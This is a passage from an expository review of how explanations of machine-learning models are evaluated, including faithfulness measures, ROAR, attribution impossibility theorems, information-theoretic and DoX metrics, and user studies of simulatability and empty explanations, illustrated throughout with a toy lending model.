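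If they are right, asking which measure is correct makes no sense until someone has decided what claim the explanation is supposed to express. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete".

The premise that the measures share a standard is partly true by construction, because Shanklin and colleagues admit a measure to their scheme only if it relies on the model's scores and nothing else about the model. None of the admitted measures can distinguish the income-first lending program from the payments-first one. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the "true reasoning process" would say that all eight measures fail to capture faithfulness. The scheme leaves out this rival concept, although Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to measures of behaviour.

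Their case against noise also has a gap, because a difference in formulas does not prove a difference in targets. A mercury thermometer and an infrared one work on different principles, but both measure temperature. The lending model provides better evidence. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank its "low income" and "short credit history" in opposite orders, and noise cannot be the reason, because the scores are exact, the formula covers all eight possible applicants, and there are no training data for an altered applicant to differ from.

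This proves that reversals can happen without noise, but does not show how often they do. The strong correlations in *DocXEval* suggest that different measures often favour the same methods when researchers average over many documents, perhaps because a poor attribution tends to fail whichever claim it is taken to make. A stated purpose may also leave some choices open. In their case study of credit notices, Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose helps to choose the reference input but does not determine how to treat features that act together.

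### Applicants who could not exist

The best evidence for noise comes from tests that remove a feature. Suppose a credit model uses age and years of employment, and a tester replaces an applicant's age with a reference value of 19 but leaves the years of employment at 25. The model still outputs a score for this impossible person, although nobody in its training data was similar. If the score changes, the tester can't tell whether the model relied on the applicant's real age or behaves erratically on unfamiliar inputs. Replacing scattered pixels in a photograph with grey can cause the same problem.

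If everyone agrees that the aim is to measure the effect of losing information, then the problem is noise in Shanklin and colleagues' sense. Tomsett and colleagues' results fit that description. When they changed only the replacement colour, the two sets of AOPC scores had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the attribution method, whereas a perfect instrument would give 1. When they compared AOPC with the single-pixel correlation measure, the correlations were only 0 to 0.34. The replacement colour therefore explains some of the disagreement, and the choice of measure appears to add much more.

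Tomsett and colleagues add that nobody can know in advance which replacement will keep a picture similar to the training data. Saifullah and colleagues tested candidate values by replacing between 10% and 80% of the features at random with each one, then chose the value that harmed the model's performance least. They reasoned that every candidate removes information, so any extra harm probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. This is sensible but not conclusive, because a replacement might also do little harm by leaving some of the information in place, as grey pixels along the outline of a dog can still show the outline.

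### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The tester calculates an attribution for every picture in the training data, replaces the most important pixels in each, and trains a new model of the same design on the altered pictures. If the new model is much less accurate than the original, the attributions must have picked out informative pixels. The new model has learned from pictures with gaps, so the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. The procedure takes a lot of computation, and Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each combination of attribution method and share of pixels removed.

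However, ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the one that needed explaining. Suppose that low income and missed payments always occur together in a lender's records, and that the lender's program uses only income. A tester deletes income from the records and trains a new program, which learns to make the same decisions from missed payments. Accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR rates income as unimportant, although the original program used nothing else. Hooker and colleagues note that when features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. ROAR thus measures how much information the removed features add to the remaining data. That may help a researcher compare attribution methods, but a refused applicant wants to know about the program that refused them. Tomsett and colleagues point out that ROAR also can't score a single explanation, and it falls outside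 Shanklin and colleagues' scheme because it changes the model.

ROAR also has a bias towards smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on small photographs. For Integrated Gradients and two other methods, the retrained models kept their accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed. For the rest, accuracy fell earlier, and the two best methods both produced smooth maps. When the researchers smoothed the maps of a third method, that method scored about as well as those two. Smoothing uses no information about the model, so it is unlikely to make a map more faithful. The score probably improved because a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing patch. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurry attributions,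 both in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD.

### A theorem about attributions

Better tests would not remove every difficulty. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some common attribution methods cannot be used reliably to answer the questions people apply them to. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the reference inputs. It is *linear* if, whenever a model's output is the sum of separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if the model consisted of that feature's effect alone.

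The problem arises even in a model whose only feature is debt. An applicant owes $5,000 and scores 0.7, and the reference applicant owes nothing and scores 0.1. Completeness requires the debt's attribution to equal the difference, 0.6, however the model scores debts between those amounts. In one model, the score rises evenly with debt, so paying off $500 lowers it to 0.64. In another, the score climbs to 0.9 at $4,000 and then falls steadily to 0.7 at $5,000, so paying off $500 raises it to 0.8. The attribution is the same in both models, but the applicant needs opposite advice. Attributions can also differ when the advice should be the same, as when two models give the same scores to everyone who owes about $5,000 but different scores to people without debts. The same problems occur in models that add up the separate effects of many features, because linearity gives each feature the attribution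 it would have had alone.

The theorem compares attributions with random guessing. Someone who randomly answers "the score rises with debt" 70% of the time has a 70% chance of being right about a model in which it rises and a 30% chance of being right about one in which it falls. These two chances add up to 100% however often the person gives that answer. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total. The same limit applies to judging whether a small change in a feature makes any difference.

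The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that features can vary continuously around the input, and that the reference inputs include values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the set of possible models includes functions made of many straight pieces, so that the score can bend between the reference input and the applicant. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. The theorem does not apply to the lending model because its features can only be 0 or 1.

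People have drawn conclusions from Shapley values that, by the theorem, do not follow in general. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

The theorem leaves several options open. If the user knows that the model is linear, the attributions are informative. For extremely small changes, the model's gradient (the slope of its score at the input) gives the right answer, whereas complete and linear attributions can still mislead. Anyone with access to the model can also query it many times. An adviser who wants to know what paying off $500 would do can enter the lower debt and read the new score. The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible models, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in a mathematical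 analysis of randomly chosen polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets.

The theorem does not prove that Shapley values are wrong, either. In the example, the debt does add 0.6 compared with having none, but that figure does not predict what happens if the debt changes slightly. This supports Shanklin and colleagues' premise that an attribution can be accurate for one claim and inaccurate for another.

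*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes a different impossibility result, which holds for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. The paper proposes giving the whole group a single attribution. In the lending model, "low income and missed payment" would together receive 0.6, and the short credit history would receive 0.1. These figures correctly predict the effect of removing the whole group or the credit history. The grouped attribution makes no prediction about removing low income alone, which the separate values of 0.3 predicted incorrectly.

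### Whether to aim for faithfulness at all

Shanklin and colleagues quote two more drastic conclusions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found some measures of faithfulness "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Azzolin and colleagues suggested that faithfulness may not be "a sensible design goal", at least for graph neural networks, which process data about connected items, such as the atoms in a molecule.

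Faithfulness is a risky target because a developer who designs an explanation method to maximise one measure of it also builds in that measure's flaws. If the measure removes one feature at a time, the method may attribute the refusal to the short credit history. Combining sufficiency with comprehensiveness wouldn't help, because naming every feature scores well on both.

Shanklin and colleagues reply that disagreement between measures is a reason to specify the goal, not to abandon it. Azzolin and colleagues give similar advice, which is to choose a measure's settings according to the task. Some uses also require faithful explanations. A doctor may use an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may use one to find the cause of an error. Both could act on the wrong grounds if the explanation misrepresents the model. But a lender making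 one specific claim, such as that a higher income alone would get the applicant the loan, can test it directly on the model without a general measure of faithfulness.

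## Measures that include what the recipient knows or asks

Measures of faithfulness compare an explanation with the model but do not account for the recipient. A letter that tells applicants their income is low may be perfectly faithful and still give them no new information. Testing every explanation on people would reveal this but would be slow and expensive. Some researchers have instead tried to develop formulas that include what the recipient already knows or might ask.

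### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a certain outcome carries none, an outcome with probability 1/2 carries one bit, and an outcome with probability 1/4 carries two. *Entropy* is the average surprise over all possible outcomes:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

Suppose again that all eight possible applicants are equally common, so the lender refuses three quarters of them. A refusal carries 0.415 bits of surprise and an approval carries 2 bits, so the entropy of the decision is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits.

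Suppose someone learns an applicant's income before guessing the decision. If the income is low, a refusal is certain. Otherwise the decision depends on the payment history, which is as uncertain as a coin toss. The two cases are equally common, so 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain on average. Learning the income therefore removes an average of 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. This reduction is the *mutual information* between income and decision.

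### What an explanation adds for one person

Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, treat explaining as reducing a person's surprise at a prediction. They represent what the person already knows by a "user summary" u, which might be a rough guess based on a few features. The value of an explanation e is its conditional mutual information with the prediction ŷ:

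I(e; ŷ | u) = H(ŷ | u) − H(ŷ | u, e)

H(ŷ | u) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows only u, and H(ŷ | u, e) is what remains once they also have the explanation. In the lending model, with the decision as the prediction, single facts have these values:

| Fact learned | Newcomer | Someone who already knows the income |
|---|---|---|
| income | 0.311 bits | 0 |
| payment history | 0.311 bits | 0.5 bits |
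| credit history | 0 | 0 |

Someone who already knows the income learns nothing from hearing it again, while the payment history removes all their remaining uncertainty. This fits the experiment about George's assault, in which people left out whatever they believed the listener already knew.

The designer chooses which explanations are permitted, for example all sets of at most three features, and the best explanation is the one with the highest value. If the model is a weighted sum and its features follow a normal distribution, regression can find the best set. The regression predicts the model's output from the user summary plus a few features, and the best set is the one that leaves the smallest squared error. This requires a user summary for every case in the data. Jung and Nardelli tested the method on an aerial photograph of Helsinki, not on people. Their model predicts the brightness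 of pixels, and the average brightness of the neighbouring pixels stands in for the user's knowledge.

The values are averages over all applicants, so they can be wrong for a particular one. Anyone who knows that our refused applicant has a low income, and knows how the lender decides, already expects the refusal, so the payment history adds no information. The 0.5 bits in the table come entirely from applicants without a low income, for whom payment history determines the decision.

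The formula also assumes that the recipient knows how often each combination of features leads to a refusal. Most applicants know their own income, payments and credit history but not the lender's rule. If u contains all three features, the formula leaves no uncertainty about the decision and gives every possible explanation a value of zero. Treating the rule itself as uncertain could fix this, but someone would then have to specify which rules the applicant considers possible and how likely each one seems to the applicant.

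The ranking also changes if the prediction is the score instead of the decision. Learning the credit history then removes one bit, because it separates 0.1 from 0.2 and 0.7 from 0.8, while learning the income still removes only 0.311 bits. Entropy depends on the number of outcomes and their probabilities, but not on how far apart the outcomes are. The regression would still select income or payment history, because it minimises squared errors, so the formula and the algorithm can select different features when the features aren't normally distributed.

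The false letter that blames a short credit history can get the highest possible score on this measure, even though credit history carries no information about the decision. Suppose the lender sends that letter to everyone it refuses, whatever their credit history, and congratulates everyone else. Anyone who sees the letter can then infer the decision, so the letter carries all 0.811 bits.

Free-text explanations raise a similar problem. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2023) defines an explanation's *relevance* as its mutual information with the input, and its *informativeness* as its mutual information with the answer. The data are pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Zhu and Rudzicz generated the explanations by giving ChatGPT each pair with its label and having it continue after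 the word "because". An explanation could therefore count as informative just by repeating the label, even if the reason it gave was poor.

### Training a model that people can predict

Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, apply the idea to the model instead of the explanation. For them, a model is explainable to a person to the extent that the person can predict its output. They define this *subjective explainability* as a constant minus H(ŷ | u), where u is now a signal from the user about each case, such as an answer to a survey. Training minimises

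average error + λ × H(ŷ | u)

and λ determines how much accuracy to give up for predictability.

The lending model leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty for someone who knows only the applicants' incomes. With a large enough λ, training would produce a model that this person can predict perfectly, such as one that ignores missed payments and refuses exactly the people with low incomes. If the model refused everybody, every user could predict all its decisions without knowing why the lender had adopted it.

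The user signals in the experiments were computed from the data, not collected from people. In one experiment, a model predicts a day's highest temperature in Nuuksio, Finland, from that day's lowest, and the user signal is the true highest temperature with some noise added. In the other, decision trees are used to detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets, and the signal records whether a tweet contains any of the five words most common in such tweets. The trees classified 92.9% of the test tweets correctly.

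In the tweet experiment, Zhang and colleagues limited the uncertainty to two bits and enforced this limit by restricting the depth of the trees. But a yes-or-no prediction never has more than one bit of entropy, so trees of any depth would have met the limit. In effect, the experiment restricted the size of the model, which is a measure of simplicity and doesn't depend on the user.

### How much error a shorter explanation must carry

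*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) also starts from information theory but leaves out the recipient. Rao defines an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and measures its simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. People can supposedly understand functions up to some length k, and Rao asks how much error an explanation of that length must contain.

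The central theorem is that an explanation significantly shorter than the model's shortest program must differ from the model on at least one input. This is almost true by definition, because if a shorter program produced all the same outputs, the model's shortest program would not be the shortest. Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation would make the original model unnecessary is close to an informal version of this theorem.

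One differing input may not matter much. Rao proves only that the largest error is at least as big as the smallest possible change in an output. For yes-or-no decisions, this means at least one wrong decision, perhaps among billions. For scores that can take any value, the smallest possible change is effectively zero, so the theorem doesn't rule out a negligible error. If the lender simplifies its formula to 0.15 + 0.6 × max(A, B), every score is off by 0.05 but no decision changes.

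Rao's conclusion that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error has the same weakness. The argument depends on the error growing as models become more complex relative to their explanations, but the proven minimum error does not grow.

Rao's more ambitious theorem, about random functions of n yes-or-no features, whose outputs follow no pattern, is false. It states that for nearly all such functions, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of 2ⁿ answers is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But an explanation could store three quarters of the table and give the more common of the remaining answers for every other input. It would be about a quarter shorter than the table and wrong on at most an eighth of all inputs. Rao's error is to undercount the possible explanations. The proof still works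 for explanations up to about 18% as long as the table, so drastically simplifying a patternless function does nearly always make the explanation wrong on at least a quarter of inputs, though a lender's model would be of little use if it had no pattern.

Rao shows that, for smooth functions, the explanation length needed for a given accuracy has an upper limit that grows exponentially with the number of features. Many models need far shorter explanations. A companion theorem is meant to show that exponential growth is unavoidable, but it fails for a function that always gives the same output, which a few words can explain exactly.

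Even if the proofs were correct, these limits would apply only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. The explanation "Your income is low and you recently missed a payment, and either was enough for a refusal" contains no error because it makes no claim about other applicants. Rao does show that an explanation covering only inputs near a given one never has to be less accurate than an equally long explanation of the whole model. Program length is also a poor guide to what people can follow. For example, a few lines of code can fill a neural network with a million pseudo-random weights. That network has low Kolmogorov complexity, but nobody could make sense of its decisions.

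### Explaining as answering questions

*From Philosophy to Interfaces* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) summarises the theory of explanation that the philosopher Peter Achinstein set out in 1983. In this theory, to explain is to answer a question correctly with the intention of making someone understand, and the question need not begin with "why". Philosophers call such an act *illocutionary* because, as with a promise, the speaker's intention makes it the act it is. On Sovrano and Vitali's reading, a lender's program that inserts two reasons into a standard letter answers a question but doesn't explain anything.

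Achinstein deliberately offered no list of question types and no way to measure how well an answer fits a question. He held that what makes something understandable depends on the interests and background of the person asking.

Sovrano and Vitali wanted to implement the theory in software. Because software has no intentions, they replaced the intention to explain with something a program can check. They propose that an explanation answers the question asked and also other basic questions the listener may have, such as why, how, what for, when and where. They call these *archetypal questions*. If someone asks how you are doing, "I am good" is merely an answer. "I am happy because I just got a paper accepted" also answers a "why" question, so they count it as an explanation. A fixed list of questions is much easier to program than an intention, but it is the same for everyone. Achinstein had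 avoided such a list because people differ.

The second source for Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, is Rudolf Carnap, who studied how to replace a vague concept with an exact one, as physicists did when they replaced "warm" with temperature. In their account, Carnap had three main criteria for a good replacement. It should be *similar* enough to the old concept to replace it in many of its uses, *exact* enough to belong to a clear framework, and *fruitful*, meaning useful in many other explanations. Simplicity was a fourth, less important criterion.

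Sovrano and Vitali apply these criteria to texts instead of concepts. They call a text similar to its subject if it contains many details about the subject, exact if those details are pertinent answers to questions, and fruitful if it helps answer many different questions. They acknowledge that Carnap meant something else by exactness.

### How DoX scores a text

Their measure is the Degree of Explainability, or DoX. It requires a text and a list of aspects that the text should explain, which for the lending model might be "refusal", "income", "payment" and "credit history". A program then does the following:

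1. It splits the text into *details*, short clauses that each connect two things, such as "angina happens when some part of your heart does not get enough oxygen".
2. It combines every aspect with every question type to form questions such as "Why a refusal?". There are eight simple types, including "what" and "why", and 17 more specific ones, such as "in what case" and "instead of what".
3. For each question, a language model converts the question and every detail about that aspect into lists of numbers. The similarity between the two lists is the detail's *pertinence*.
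4. It drops details with a pertinence below 0.15, and details that nearly repeat a better one.
5. It adds up the pertinence of the remaining details for each question, then averages these totals over all aspects and question types.

In symbols, with A the set of aspects, Q the set of question types, and p(d, q, a) the pertinence of detail d to question type q about aspect a:

average DoX = Σ p(d, q, a) / (|A| × |Q|)

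Sovrano and Vitali tested the sentence about angina against six aspects, including "heart", "stroke" and "symptom". It scored 0.29 overall, with a high of 0.59 for questions about effects and 0 for "who" and "when" questions. A sentence about having an article accepted by a journal scored 0 because it mentioned none of the six aspects.

Because the program adds up details, lengthening a text can raise its score, and there is no maximum. Sovrano and Vitali defend the sum, arguing that an average would not allow comparisons between shorter and longer texts. They also give every question type equal weight, although they cite research suggesting that users of AI systems care most about "why" questions.

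### Tests of DoX

Sovrano and Vitali first checked whether removing a system's explanations lowers the score. They used a credit approval system, which shows applicants what to change to get a loan, and a heart disease predictor, which shows how much each measurement contributed to the estimated risk. The average DoX fell from 1.52 to 0.46 for the credit system and from 1.49 to 0.53 for the heart system. These drops are unsurprising, since the list of aspects included the things the explanations were about.

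The credit explanations also received a separate score for each question type. With one of the two language models tested, they scored 1.53 for "why" and 1.46 for "where". With the other, they scored 0.87 for "when" and 0.64 for "why". An explanation of which factors would change a loan decision has little to do with time or place, so the program may be detecting whether a text is about loans more than whether it answers a particular question.

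The other evidence comes from two studies with 192 participants in total. In the credit study, 103 people recruited online took a seven-question quiz. About half saw only the standard page with the decision and its explanation. The others could also click on words to open overviews, which a program had compiled from 58 web pages. Sovrano and Vitali excluded some participants and analysed the answers of 97. The group with the overviews did better on the quiz as a whole (p = 0.036). The difference was clearer in a later analysis of the five questions that the standard page didn't answer (p = 0.007). However, people were no more satisfied with the overviews and rated them significantly more cumbersome.

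In the heart study, 89 university students took an 18-question quiz using either the standard page or one of three versions with material from 103 more web pages. The standard page lacked the answers to 15 of the questions. One of the three versions was a document of more than 50 printed pages, another organised the material by "how" and "why", and the last also let people type in their own questions. On those 15 questions, all three groups did better than the standard-page group, with p-values from 0.0002 to 0.02.

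The average DoX rose from 1.19 for the standard credit page to 18.75 with the extra web pages, and from 0.21 to 21.59 for the heart system. Sovrano and Vitali conclude that their experiments "clearly and undoubtedly" confirm that DoX measures explainability.

The studies support a narrower conclusion. For each system, they compare one short text with one collection of material about a hundred times as large, so a word count would have predicted the results equally well. The quizzes included questions such as "What is a Thallium stress test?", which the extra pages answered. Such knowledge can be useful, but it differs from understanding why a model made its decision. In the credit study, people with the standard page could also search the web, so they had access to more information than the page contained. The three richer heart systems had the same DoX because they used the same material,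 although one gave people a very long document and another let them ask questions. Sovrano and Vitali accept that DoX cannot replace user studies for judging how well a system presents its material.

### A long false letter

DoX deliberately does not measure whether a text is correct. Sovrano and Vitali assume that it is and recommend checking this with other measures. They note that Carnap's criteria do not mention truth and that science has produced good explanations that turned out to be false. By their own account, however, Achinstein's theory does require a correct answer.

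Suppose the lender's true letter contains two details. Its false letter about credit history contains six, because it has been padded with remarks on how long the applicant has had an account, why lenders care about this and when to apply again. If each detail has a pertinence of 0.5 to the question "Why a refusal?", the true letter scores 1 and the false one scores 3. Checking both letters against the formula would reveal which one is false. But a true letter padded with irrelevant facts about credit would pass that check and still score higher than the short one, though it might make the decision harder to understand.

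Carnap's criteria also apply to DoX itself, as a proposed replacement for the vague concept of explainability. DoX is exact, because the same text, aspects and language model always give the same score. It does less well on similarity to the original concept. A lender can raise its score by sending a longer false letter, but few people would say that this made its decision more explainable.

*An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (Sovrano, Lognoul and Bacchelli, 2023) later added a filter and examined how six online platforms explain the order in which they list products, hotels or web pages. For each question on a checklist, a program finds the 20 most pertinent passages. GPT-4, a language model, then filters out those that don't answer the question and combines the rest into one answer. The final score is the DoX of this answer multiplied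 by the highest pertinence among the passages it draws on. The study reports promising agreement between its automated tools and human judgements. The filter cannot check whether Google's description of its ranking, for example, matches what Google's software does.

Three legal experts also rated the documentation by hand, on a scale from 1 to 5. Google's roughly 87,000 words averaged 2.1, while Bing's 15,000 or so averaged 3.5, the highest of the six platforms, although the experts disagreed more about these two platforms than the others. When 134 people without legal training compared Tripadvisor with Booking, they found that Tripadvisor better explained how its ranking worked, while Booking gave better advice on how to improve a ranking. A hotel owner and a regulator could therefore reasonably disagree about which platform gave the better explanation, and a single score would not show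 why.

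## Explainability as what people can do with an explanation

A program can calculate a letter's DoX without anyone reading the letter. A more direct test is to give the letter to people and see what they can do with it. Some researchers therefore consider a model explainable to the extent that explanations help people with a task, such as predicting its decisions or catching its mistakes.

### Three levels of evaluation

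Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels. *Application-grounded* evaluation uses real users and real tasks. For example, researchers might count doctors' diagnostic errors with and without a model's explanations. An important comparison is how much human-written explanations help with the same task. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks so that laypeople can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations or predict what the model will do. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and relies on a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree.

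A lender could evaluate explainability at any of these levels by counting the terms in its formula, asking volunteers to predict its decisions about invented applicants, or following refused applicants through their next application. Counting terms takes by far the least effort, but only following applicants shows whether the letters help the people who receive them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim want the levels to support one another. Researchers should check a proxy against human performance and make sure that a simplified task preserves what matters in the real one. To find out what matters, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest building a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and people's performance in the cells. A computer could then look for patterns, such as whether tasks done under time pressure need similar explanations. They concede that each cell would require an expensive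 experiment.

### Predicting what a model will do

Many human-grounded experiments measure *simulatability*, how well a person can predict a model's output. Lipton used the word more strictly, for models whose calculations a person can work through. In *forward simulation*, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and say what would have to change to get a different output. Some researchers instead change the input and ask people to predict the new output.

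Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant (1, 1, 1) only that the reason was "low income", and the applicant concludes that nothing else matters.

| Case | Applicant's prediction | Lending model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| someone whose only mark is low income | refusal | refusal |
| someone whose only mark is a missed payment | approval | refusal |
| the same applicant with a longer credit history | refusal | refusal |
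| the same applicant with a higher income | approval | refusal |

The last mistake is the harmful one, because the missed payment alone is still enough for a refusal. The lender's statement was true, but the applicant took it to mean that a higher income would guarantee approval. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an interview study with nine participants, examines this kind of misunderstanding, in which people conclude more from the explanation of a single decision than it can support.

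The applicant's rule still predicts the right decision for six of the eight possible applicants. Answering "refusal" every time is also right for six of the eight, and requires no explanation. A fair test therefore needs equal numbers of approvals and refusals. It also needs new cases, because a letter that begins "We refused you because" states the decision it explains.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

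In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. For the ordinary apartments, all versions of the model predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

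The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. Those with a model guessed its prediction for each apartment, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, worse even than people who saw no coefficients.

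Being able to predict the simple model didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, their estimates were no closer to the model's than the estimates of people given an eight-feature black box. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had just copied the model.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it set the price much too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average.

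In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. They tested this on another 800 people by warning half of them about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible coefficients again made people less likely to correct the price when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one.

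The harm therefore seems avoidable, and it may be limited to laypeople pricing apartments. The researchers used the coefficients to find the model's weakness. They could see how heavily the model weighted bathrooms, so they invented the three-bathroom apartment. An auditor with an afternoon to study a model may likewise benefit from details that distract someone working quickly through a dozen cases.

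### Whether explanations improve predictions

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested explanations added to two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses in 39 tests.

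In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a network's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. The networks were wrong in half of the forward cases, so students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the network's output for an altered input, before and after seeing an explanation of its output for the original.

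Before seeing explanations, students were correct about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on personal records. Only two of the five methods clearly improved accuracy. LIME raised it by 11 percentage points on personal records (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), and a method that compares each case with a typical example raised it by 9.5 points on counterfactual tests (interval about 1 to 18). Combining several kinds of explanation had no clear benefit.

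Hase and Bansal may have missed real benefits because their intervals are wide. They may also have found false ones, because they made ten comparisons by type of data and another ten by type of test. Even if the methods were useless, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. No group repeated the forward test without explanations, so some of the gain could also have come from studying the examples twice.

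One of their failures resembles the "low income" letter. The network had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and an explanation from the anchors method identified the word "bittersweet". Students then predicted the network's rating of a version with "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other changes. The explanation didn't help because it covered only sentences that contained "bittersweet". Across all the methods, 7 of 13 answers were correct. Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations would distinguish what is sufficient for an output from what is necessary.

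Other simulation studies have equally mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one study in which marking parts of a picture did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about the picture, and another in which people could predict a model's output from certain explanations alone.

In a larger experiment, which type of explanation worked better depended on both the data and the question. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict how neural networks would classify wines or mushrooms. Participants learned an approximation of the network in the form of a small decision tree, a weighted sum or a mixture of the two. On mushrooms, with the explanation in view, people with the tree were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people with the weights. On wine, when participants had to rely on memory, people who had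 learned the weights were right more often than those who had learned the tree (72.3% against 63.9%).

In the counterfactual task, participants had to change the network's decision by altering one feature. On the wine dataset, 43.6% of attempts succeeded with the weights and 26.8% with the tree, while on the mushroom dataset there was no significant difference. A developer who had tested only one dataset could easily have picked the wrong format for the other. The limit of one change also matters, because no single change would get our refused applicant approved, so the task would have no correct answer in that case.

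A recent meta-analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone, and the advantage was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This comparison was exploratory, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. The analysis also excluded simple predictive models, so it has little bearing on a credit formula. In studies that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

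### Reasons without content

An explanation can also affect people even if it contains no information. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had experimenters approach 120 people at a university copying machine and ask to go first. Some gave no reason, some said they were in a rush, and others said "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using the machine. Psychologists call such an empty reason *placebic*. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

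| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| large | 24% agreed | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one, apparently because people then paid attention to what the experimenter had said. The groups had only 15 to 25 people each. A partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), questioned whether people comply without thinking even for small favours, since people were less willing to help when the reason was within the asker's control.

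Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in a mock nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten received no explanations, ten received real ones, and ten received empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The app then recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people did in each of the other two groups. Trust ratings were also similar for the empty and real explanations.

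Participants were also asked whether they felt they had understood how the app processed the data. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed, compared with six of the ten who had real explanations and eight of the ten who had empty ones, which contained no information about the processing. Groups of ten are too small to show that empty explanations work better than real ones, and Eiband and colleagues report their results only descriptively.

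Poor explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to tell winning Eurovision songs from losing ones, and fewer followed the AI's prediction when it came with a plausible but bogus explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised trust, and they lowered it for the most accurate classifier.

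These results may be compatible, because anyone can check a strange explanation against the song or picture, but users cannot check a reason like "necessary for the algorithm". Applicants could not check a loan refusal that cites "our scoring criteria" either, but a loan matters a lot to most of them, and in the copying-machine experiment the empty reason stopped working when more was at stake.

### Asking people whether they understand

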